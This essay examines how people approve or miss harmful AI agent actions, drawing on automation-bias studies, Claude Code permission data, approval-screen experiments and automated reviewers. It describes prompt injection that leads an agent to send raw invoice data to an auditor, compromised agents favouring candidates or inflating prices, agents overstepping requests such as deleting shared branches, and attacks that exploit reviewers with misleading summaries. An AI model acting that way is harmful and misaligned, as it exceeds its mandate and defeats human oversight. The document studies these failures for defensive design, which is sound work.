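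Aviation Today also describes a related experiment in which professional pilots did no better than the students, who had no flying experience and little at stake beyond course credit. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

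Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from a computer similarly made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their experience, though the least experienced seemed most inclined to follow them. The pattern may be reversed among pilots, since Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more likely to overlook problems their automation had not flagged.

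Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that neither practice nor instructions remove them. They argue that people with several things to do give less attention to whatever the automation seems to be handling, so complacency appears when other tasks compete for their attention. This explains the pilots' questionnaire answers. Training can teach someone which indicators confirm a fire, but these pilots already knew that and had no reason to check the indicators at that moment.

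Skitka tried some obvious remedies in a later experiment with 144 students, on a shorter version of the same task:

- **A second person.** Some students worked alone and others in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot.
- **Training.** One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and another that they must. A third group heard about automation bias itself, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.
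- **A reminder.** Half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

Only the lesson about automation bias made a difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. It did not help them notice events the aid failed to announce. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion therefore seems slightly too strong when applied to following bad advice, although students just warned about this error still made it 43 per cent of the time.

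The result for pairs casts doubt on requiring two people in an office to approve a recovery from wages. The co-pilots shared responsibility with the pilot and were also doing multiplication problems, so a second signature from someone busy with other work probably adds little. Two people who each had to examine the case separately might do better.

All of these people received advice while doing something else. An approval prompt ought to be easier to handle, because the agent stops and the reviewer has only the question to consider.

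### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, reports a direct test of whether people stop harmful actions when asked to approve them. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Claude Code is its agent for writing software. It runs commands on the user's computer and can ask permission for each one.

1. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not that their approvals were the subject.
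2. The testers worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its prompts as they came up.
3. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.
4. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command existed only as text on the screen, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic then compared them with its own automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

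| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Automated reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the software could have stopped a command alone, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent. The software would have caught 937 of these, and the testers would have added six. If the two had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the software allowed, not six. This suggests that commands that got past the software were also harder for people to recognise, which weakens one common argument for keeping a person as a backstop, that people notice different things from machines.

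The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. If the same pattern held for a caseworker who gets 200 prompts a day, the lower rate would apply to three quarters of them.

### How much weight the result can bear

With 1,053 testers, the 13.6 per cent figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The doubts are about who ran the test and how closely it resembled real work.

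Anthropic sells the product and published the result in the announcement that made automated review the default on most of its plans. The company also benefits when agents run longer without stopping. It had an outside vendor record the approvals, but it does not report what the dangerous commands were, how much programming the testers knew, or how many harmless commands the automated reviewer blocked in this study. Software that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent, so the 89 per cent score alone does not show that the software is the better reviewer. The finding about people rests on a count of 910 approvals and does not depend on that comparison.

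The test environment probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. The files were not theirs, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do harm. A developer has more reason to stop a command that would delete her own unfinished work, and she knows better what she would lose. But the testers also had reasons to be more careful, because they knew that someone was watching and the planted command was clearly dangerous. The mistaken suspension of the claimant with the back pay, by contrast, looks just like a correct one.

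The decline from 17 to 5 per cent over a session may partly reflect which testers saw the late commands, rather than fatigue alone. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and some careful testers may never reach it, so the late commands may have gone mostly to fast clickers. Giving every tester the same number of prompts and placing the command at random among them would rule this out, but Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to show it.

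Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study measures the group's average but not how much individuals differ. One tester in seven might catch nearly every such command while the rest catch almost none, or every tester might catch about one in seven. Finding the careful people and assigning them the approvals would help the benefits office only in the first case. For the same reason, the study doesn't show whether people would improve after learning that they had let a dangerous command through.

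Even a catch rate this low may be worth having if a prompt costs very little. In the invented benefits office example, 2 per cent of suspensions are wrong, and each error costs 3,000 euros. A 20-second glance that caught 13.6 per cent of the errors would cost about 28 cents and prevent an average loss of about 8 euros. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, which may be closer to the truth for an agent's routine steps, the same glance would prevent an average loss of about 4 cents, about a seventh of its cost. The low catch rate is therefore a strong reason not to prompt for every action, but a much weaker reason not to prompt for suspensions, provided the office does not treat the prompt as its main protection.

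### What a 97 per cent approval rate can show

The same article reports that people using Claude Code in their own work approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic infers that many of them are clicking by reflex. The company may be right, but the approval rate is poor evidence for that inference.

An approval rate mainly reflects how often the agent proposes something acceptable. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A developer who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else approves 99.9 per cent of her prompts, compared with 100 per cent for one who approves everything without reading it. Both rates are above 97 per cent. If dangerous commands are that rare, users must refuse most of the 3 per cent for other reasons, such as a change to the wrong file. To measure how well people review, researchers have to know which actions were harmful and count how many of those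 were approved, as the experiment did.

When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, far more often than they reject single commands. This is evidence against the idea that they accept whatever a machine proposes. A plan may engage them more because it concerns what they want to achieve, while a single command may be one technical step among dozens. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily harmful. The user may have changed her mind or left something out of the request, and plans may be wrong more often than commands. Nobody in this study planted a dangerous step in a plan, so the rejection rate doesn't show whether users would have caught one.

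Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Five per cent allowed any such command, and another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one letting the agent run any Python program. The share of users with such permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62 per cent had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again", and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

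These habits mean that prompts protect people less than the experiment alone would suggest, because people can't refuse commands they are never shown. If dangerous commands were spread evenly over sessions, and people caught 13.6 per cent of those they saw, turning the checks off in a quarter of sessions would lower the share of all dangerous commands they stopped to about 10 per cent. Standing permissions would reduce it further. These habits also make the 97 per cent figure harder to interpret, since it covers only the prompts that people have left switched on.

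Harmful actions sometimes get through in real work. Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to the use of their data. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly asked for. The rate in ordinary sessions should be much lower, because these were flagged as suspicious. A model graded the harm, and a standing permission may have let some of the actions through without anyone seeing them.

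### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

People did much better in an experiment where they watched an agent work and could object at any point. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a web-browsing agent meets dark patterns, which are page designs that trick or pressure visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight of the tasks themselves and oversaw Operator, an OpenAI agent, on the other eight by watching recordings of it. Letting the video run meant approval, and skipping ahead meant disagreement.

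Overseers avoided the trick more often than people working alone in ten of the sixteen tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. These are some of the larger differences, together with both of the tasks in which overseers did worse:

| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded checkbox | 45% | 82% |
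| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Misleading claims about what other people chose | 100% | 91% |

Each percentage is based on about eleven people, so a difference of one person changes it by about nine percentage points. The large gains in the first two rows are therefore more believable than the small loss in the last.

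Overseers did well mainly because they were quick to stop. Tang and colleagues report that participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They avoided many tricks without recognising them, and were slightly less likely than people working alone to report noticing anything manipulative. Several had looked only at the item the agent chose. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

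Stopping the agent at the first oddity works well when every website contains a trick, as all sixteen in the experiment did. In ordinary use most pages are harmless, so the same habit would interrupt a lot of good work. Because the experiment included no harmless websites, it cannot show how often participants would have stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Participants also lost nothing by refusing and skipping ahead, whereas a caseworker who refuses a suspension adds to his own queue.

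Approval prompts may have been least useful in the tasks where the agent most needed them. In earlier tests without an overseer, Operator stopped to ask its user for confirmation in five of the sixteen tasks. Human overseers later did worst in those same five, with avoidance rates from 25 to 82 per cent. Operator could identify a sensitive step, such as creating an account, and hand the decision to a person, but that person often could not see what was wrong with the page either.

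### Noticing that an agent has turned

If somebody has tampered with the agent, a person may need to notice more than a single bad action. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete everyday and professional tasks with agents that had been secretly compromised by the researchers. For example, a recruiting agent favoured one candidate because of a note hidden in a CV, and an AI travel agent inflated a price to promote a particular vendor. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

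Participants noticed that something was wrong 8.6 per cent of the time when they had seen only a general notice at the start. The rate was 20 per cent with a reminder beside every answer and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted their work when the output looked suspicious. They could say what had gone wrong only 2.7 per cent of the time with the opening notice and 17.2 per cent with the interrupting alert.

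Li and colleagues also count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, as having noticed an attack, so the lower figures probably refer to tasks, of which each person did three. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, which makes the differences between the warnings less certain than the low overall rate. The figures also come from answers to a question and don't measure refusals. Somebody can feel uneasy and carry on, or reject a bad result without suspecting the agent.

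Technical expertise did not help either. Participants with advanced IT or coding skills noticed something 6.8 per cent of the time with the opening notice, compared with 9.6 per cent for the others, and they also did slightly worse with the other two warnings. These gaps are too small to show that experts are worse. Participants who said they frequently check AI output noticed 8.3 per cent of the attacks, compared with 8.2 per cent for those who said they check less often. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking caseworkers whether they read before approving.

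Whether people noticed an attack depended more on the task than on the person. With the interrupting alert, they noticed half of the attacks when the agent was searching the web, where they could check an answer fairly easily, but 15 per cent when it was comparing ways to travel, which took more work to verify.

### What would settle the question

The experiments studied students, paid testers, volunteers and pilots in a simulator, none of whom was deciding real cases from their own workload, as the benefits office's staff do. The audit of Michigan's fraud findings covered real cases but could not isolate the effect of human review. To settle the question, somebody with no stake in the agent or in the office's savings would need to plant known errors among the actions that people approve in their ordinary jobs.

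The software would hold any planted suspension that a caseworker approved, so no claimant would lose money. The test should also include unusual but correct suspensions, because a caseworker who refused everything unusual would score well if the researchers counted only caught errors. Each caseworker would need to see many planted cases, spread at random through the day and over several months. The office could then tell whether a few careful people caught most of the errors, and whether the decline in the Anthropic study came from fatigue or from people who click through quickly.

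Such a test need not be very large. Researchers would need about 105 planted errors early in the day and 105 later to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 17 per cent of errors caught to 5 per cent, at the usual level of statistical significance. Ten caseworkers who each reviewed two planted cases a day would finish in a little over two weeks, though the test would need to run somewhat longer because one person's answers tend to be similar.

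Rare errors are harder to study. Planting two wrong cases among the forty that a caseworker examines each day would make at least one case in twenty wrong, and people may look harder when errors are that common. If real errors are closer to one in 1,000, the researchers would have to plant wrong cases at about that rate, and the same ten caseworkers, each examining forty cases a day, would need about two years to reach 210 planted cases.

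The office would also need to let agents handle a group of cases without asking for approval, within the same limits, and compare the harm that reaches claimants. A caseworker who catches 14 per cent of the errors may still be protecting people if nothing else would stop those suspensions, but he adds almost nothing if a two-week notice period would have revealed the same errors.

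## Do better approval screens and forced pauses improve judgement?

A reviewer may approve a harmful action because they didn't stop to think about it, or because the screen didn't show anything that revealed the harm. Designers can make people think before they answer, or give them better information. In some experiments, each approach has helped people resist bad proposals. Each can also take time, and people who get better at resisting bad proposals also seem to reject a few more good ones.

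### Three ways to interrupt a quick yes

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think about a decision instead of answering by habit. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to work through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or rule out an alternative. In the benefits office, the caseworker could record his own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, wait a set time for the recommendation to appear, or click a button to ask for it.

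Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people form a general opinion of an AI system and act on that, seldom weighing each explanation on its merits. If so, better explanations would achieve little unless something made people read them.

Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them with estimates of the change in carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Participants worked with two designs each. Some designs showed the suggestion at once, some used forcing (the wait was 30 seconds), and one offered no AI. These are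 the results for picking the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, meaning how often people followed wrong advice, by 16 percentage points. When the AI's advice was wrong, people still did much worse than those with no AI. When they also had to choose the best replacement, which was harder, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which could be chance.

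Forcing did not make people more accurate overall, because they also seem to have used good advice less. Going by the published averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67 per cent with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduced reliance on the AI's correct answers. A benefits office might accept that trade-off for suspensions but not for emergency food payments.

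The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives the office no reason to choose the slowest. A 30-second wait before each of 200 recommendations would take 100 minutes of the caseworker's day, while clicking a button takes a second or two.

### Who benefited, and what they thought of it

Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, and split them in half on that measure. In the half that enjoys it more, forcing cut overreliance from 77 to 57 per cent. In the other half, overreliance fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard, and so widens the gap between them and everyone else.

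The evidence for that gap is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who picked the right ingredient rose by similar amounts in both halves of the participants, 21 percentage points in one and 17 in the other. The halves differed more clearly when people also had to choose the best replacement. Assigning approvals to caseworkers because they enjoy puzzles would therefore be premature.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). Average trust and preference differed little, but people who enjoy thinking liked and trusted the forcing designs less, even though they benefited from them. People also tended to perform worst on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system most. An office that let caseworkers vote on their approval screen could therefore easily choose the least helpful one.

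### Later experiments are less encouraging

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative AI conversations, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three designs meant to force deliberation failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking).

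An AI agent's plan might be a better place to make people stop and think, because correcting a plan can prevent many bad actions at once. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step. One group had to identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

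In one experiment, people who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who imagined failures accepted it most often. This suggests that some questions work better than others. But neither group differed reliably from people who clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't show that asking a question works better than asking none.

The paper's statistics also conflict. The group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the raw results, but the least accurate in a model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. The model reverses the order of all four groups. It also shows flawed plans as easier to judge than sound ones, while the raw results show the opposite. Both reversals would appear if the model had counted wrong answers as right ones, in which case its results would favour the questions about assumptions. Until Ghosh and colleagues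 resolve this, their study is weak evidence either way.

How well forcing works may depend on how hard it is to check the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* describes forcing as a change in effort, because it makes people do work they would otherwise have skipped. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. A 30-second pause might therefore help the caseworker if the payslip were on the screen, but not if he saw only "income mismatch, suspend?"

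### A true prompt that hides the harm

A prompt can describe an action accurately and still mislead the person who approves it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the company's external auditor summary totals only.
2. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains hidden instructions, an instance of prompt injection.
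3. Following those instructions, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
4. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The action is forbidden because of where the file's contents came from, which the prompt doesn't show. Nothing else in the request is a problem, since the agent may use email, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure and contrast it with a local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, which a reviewer can recognise from the request alone.

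This example shows that a catch rate can be low even when reviewers are paying attention. A reviewer who gave the prompt his full attention for ten minutes would still approve it, so a warning about automation bias or a forced wait would not help him.

Simpler prompts can be just as uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 31 of 290 reports of problems with agents partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also means approving any code inside the script.

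### Four screens, 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent handling email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six requests were harmless and six broke the user's instructions, some on their own and some through their cumulative effect.

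The simplest screen briefly described the action. Another added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A fuller screen also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant earlier steps to the pending action and showed their combined effect.

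| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Time for 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 54 minutes |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 2 hours 9 minutes |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1 hour 51 minutes |

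Most of the improvement came from adding information. Volunteers who saw the short description approved 66 of 120 harmful requests, while those who saw the full log approved 39. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although each group had only 20 people.

The further improvement from organising the same facts is much less certain. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. But each group had only 20 people, so a few unusually careful or careless volunteers could account for the difference. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger could be substantially better than the log or slightly worse. Even if every decision were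 independent, researchers would need about 460 harmful requests per screen to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of the size observed, nearly four times as many as in this experiment.

The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with the ledger and seven of 30 with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files on its way out.

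### What the ledger does differently

Hossain and colleagues built the ledger on four design principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction, "summary totals only", so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- **Bind the approval to the exact action.** The screen shows the actual tool, file and recipient, and the system checks again if any of them changes after the review.
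- **Put the consequence together.** One statement explains that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor.
- **Keep every claim checkable.** The reviewer can open the events behind the statement, and the screen shows where evidence is missing.

The reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction and decide whether it is a violation, because the statement doesn't label it as one.

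The facts come from a separate monitor that records what the agent does and traces which files came from which data. It never relies on the agent's own account, which an attacker may be able to influence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks that would give reviewers harmless-looking summaries and exploit their automation bias.

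In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions, attack runs that ended in harm fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed 4 fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

The volunteers saw only correct statements. They might have trusted a wrong statement more than a bare log, because it would have looked as if someone had already checked it. Hossain and colleagues say a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries is a necessary next step.

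### What the better screen would cost an office

The times in the last column of the table assume 200 prompts a day, a workload invented for the benefits office. That number is plausible for an agent that asks about every step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who switched approvals off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The totals are probably too low because they are based on the median decision time, and a few long decisions usually pull the average above the median.

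Moving from the short description to the ledger would add about 56 minutes of reading to the caseworker's day, which would cost 47 euros at the 50 euros an hour used earlier. Suppose, as before, that four of the day's 200 suspensions are wrong and each of those does 3,000 euros of harm. If the experiment's rates carried over, a caseworker using the ledger would stop about 1.2 more wrong suspensions a day, preventing about 3,700 euros of harm, but would also refuse about 11 more correct ones. At 100 euros each in delay, those refusals would cost about 1,100 euros, more than 20 times as much as the extra reading.

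The ledger would still be worth having on those figures. But if only one suspension in 1,000 were wrong, it would prevent about 185 euros of harm a day and cause more than 1,100 euros of delay. The share of correct decisions is a misleading measure here. In the experiment, where half of the requests were harmful, that share rose from 68 per cent with the short description to 81 per cent with the ledger. If four suspensions in 200 were wrong and error rates stayed the same, the ledger would lower the share from 91 to 86 per cent, because the caseworker should approve nearly all the cases.

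People would probably behave differently if harmful requests were rare. They might be less suspicious, and so refuse fewer good suspensions but also catch fewer bad ones. The experiment cannot show which change would be larger.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

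In the opening study, participants supervised the agent through its usual display, a long list of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a young visitor and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

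Next, the researchers replaced the list with three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's process, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the checklist. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The flowchart showed them that process, but the mistake was in how the agent had carried out one of its steps.

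The final study compared the usual display with one that combined the checklist with links to the agent's full record. With the combined display, participants who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 per cent against 73 per cent, a difference of two decisions out of 48. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the combined display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

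These findings are tentative because the study had only 12 participants. The interval for the time saved on spotting errors includes zero, and the interval for the rise in false confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

Hossain and colleagues found the opposite pattern for confidence, which matched people's performance slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The source of the information may explain the difference between the two studies. The checklist in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues followed the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. The ledger stated recorded facts and gave no verdict. But its statements were always correct, so the experiment did not test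 whether volunteers would have stayed as well calibrated if some statements had been wrong.

This is a reason for the benefits office to be careful about using ticks on the approval screen. "Income checked ✓" beside the claimant with the back pay would be true in a sense, since the agent did compare two records. A note about the unusually large payment would give the caseworker something to investigate.

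### One action, a batch or a whole plan

Better approval screens would be more practical if the caseworker had fewer of them to read. An office can reduce the number by asking him to approve batches of actions or whole plans instead of single actions, but each option hides different information from him.

Approving actions one at a time lets the caseworker refuse one suspension without stopping the rest, but as the auditor example shows, he may not see what earlier steps contributed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, found that those who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary read its approval requests less closely. They may reasonably feel that they are already checking, but they can miss a harmful action if they look away at the wrong moment.

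Batching cases makes it easier to spot an error they share, such as one involving the same employer's back pay. But a reviewer could also approve one wrong suspension along with 29 correct ones, because a single click approves the whole batch. None of the experiments above tested batches. A fair test would include both kinds of error, since a batch screen could help reviewers catch shared errors but make isolated ones harder to catch.

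Rules set in advance, such as standing permissions, are another way to reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared such rules with approving each action. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something.

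The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. The rules did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment cannot show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt protected by the rules they had just written.

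Plan approval takes the least time. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they pay attention to plans, but the study by Ghosh and colleagues gives little reason to expect that users find the flaws. A plan also leaves out whatever the agent has yet to discover. In the aquarium example, the agent's answer depended on whether the family lived in Washington State, but this question came up only when the agent reached the price list. In the auditor example, the agent read the vendor's note only after it had started work, so the user could have already approved a sound plan to reconcile the invoices, total them and send the totals.

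Plan approval and action approval can support each other. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before they start. The reviewer in the ledger case needs that information, because "summary totals only" is a condition on the whole task that can be used to judge a single email. At the benefits office, the manager could approve a plan that says "telephone families with small children before any suspension". Each later prompt for such a family would then show the condition and whether anyone had made the call.

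### A trial long enough for the novelty to wear off

The best-supported improvement is to show reviewers the exact action, the user's original instructions and what the agent has done so far. In the Hossain experiment, this cut harmful approvals by about two fifths, but it more than doubled the time per decision and raised reviewers' workload from 27 to 44 on a 100-point scale. Organising this information may improve results further and seems to save some of the added time. The evidence for forced pauses is weaker. They reduced overreliance by some measures in one experiment but failed in other experiments.

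All of these effects were measured in short sessions. Hossain's volunteers spent about 20 minutes on the task, and participants in the meal experiment spent about 15. People read a new screen partly because it is new. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a single session went on, and by the third month of using the ledger, people could be clicking through it without reading.

A trial in a working office could test whether the ledger's advantage lasts. It might assign 20 caseworkers to the short description and 20 to the ledger for twelve weeks, and plant one known error a day among each person's ordinary cases. The first three weeks and the last three would each yield 300 planted errors per screen. If the ledger began with the 31-point advantage it had in the experiment, researchers would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of half in that advantage. They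 would need more people if caseworkers changed at very different rates.

The planted errors should be clear-cut, because a caseworker who approves a doubtful case may simply disagree with the researchers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A few of the ledger's statements should also omit a key fact, to test whether caseworkers still open the evidence.

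The researchers should record how long each decision takes and how many correct suspensions the caseworkers refuse. Practised caseworkers read faster, so shorter times alone would not be a bad sign. But if the median decision time on the ledger fell from 33 seconds towards 16 and the catch rate also fell, the caseworkers would probably have stopped reading the information the office had added.

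## Can software take over the reviewer's job?

Software does not lose attention as it reviews more cases. In the Anthropic experiment, the company's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6 per cent, and Anthropic reports that the software's rate did not change with the length of the session. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer automated reviewers to ordinary users. Published miss rates for these reviewers range from under 1 per cent to 81 per cent, largely because the testers chose very different actions.

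### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code that lets a second AI model answer the approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, describes a mistake that auto mode should prevent. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer.

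Auto mode sorts an agent's actions like this:

1. Reading and searching files need no review, because they change nothing. Actions that match a user's narrow standing permission, such as running a code formatter, also go straight ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead too. Anthropic's reasoning is that the user can inspect them later through version control, which keeps earlier copies.
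3. Most other actions, including the deletion, go to the reviewing model for a quick check. It answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the same model looks again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the session ends.

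Auto mode ignores the broadest standing permissions, such as those that let an agent run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the reviewer. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that always block an action or always require a person's approval still apply before the model reviews anything. The benefits office could therefore keep an approval prompt for every suspension and let the software review the agent's other actions.

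### What the reviewing model reads

In March the reviewing model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because they might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and the results of the agent's earlier actions, because they might contain instructions that a stranger had hidden in a document. When Anthropic tested including everything, the reviewer was worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. Showing it only the actions produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

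The model compares each action with more than 20 rules against things like irreversible deletion, switching off logs and sending internal data outside. It then checks whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic tells it to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

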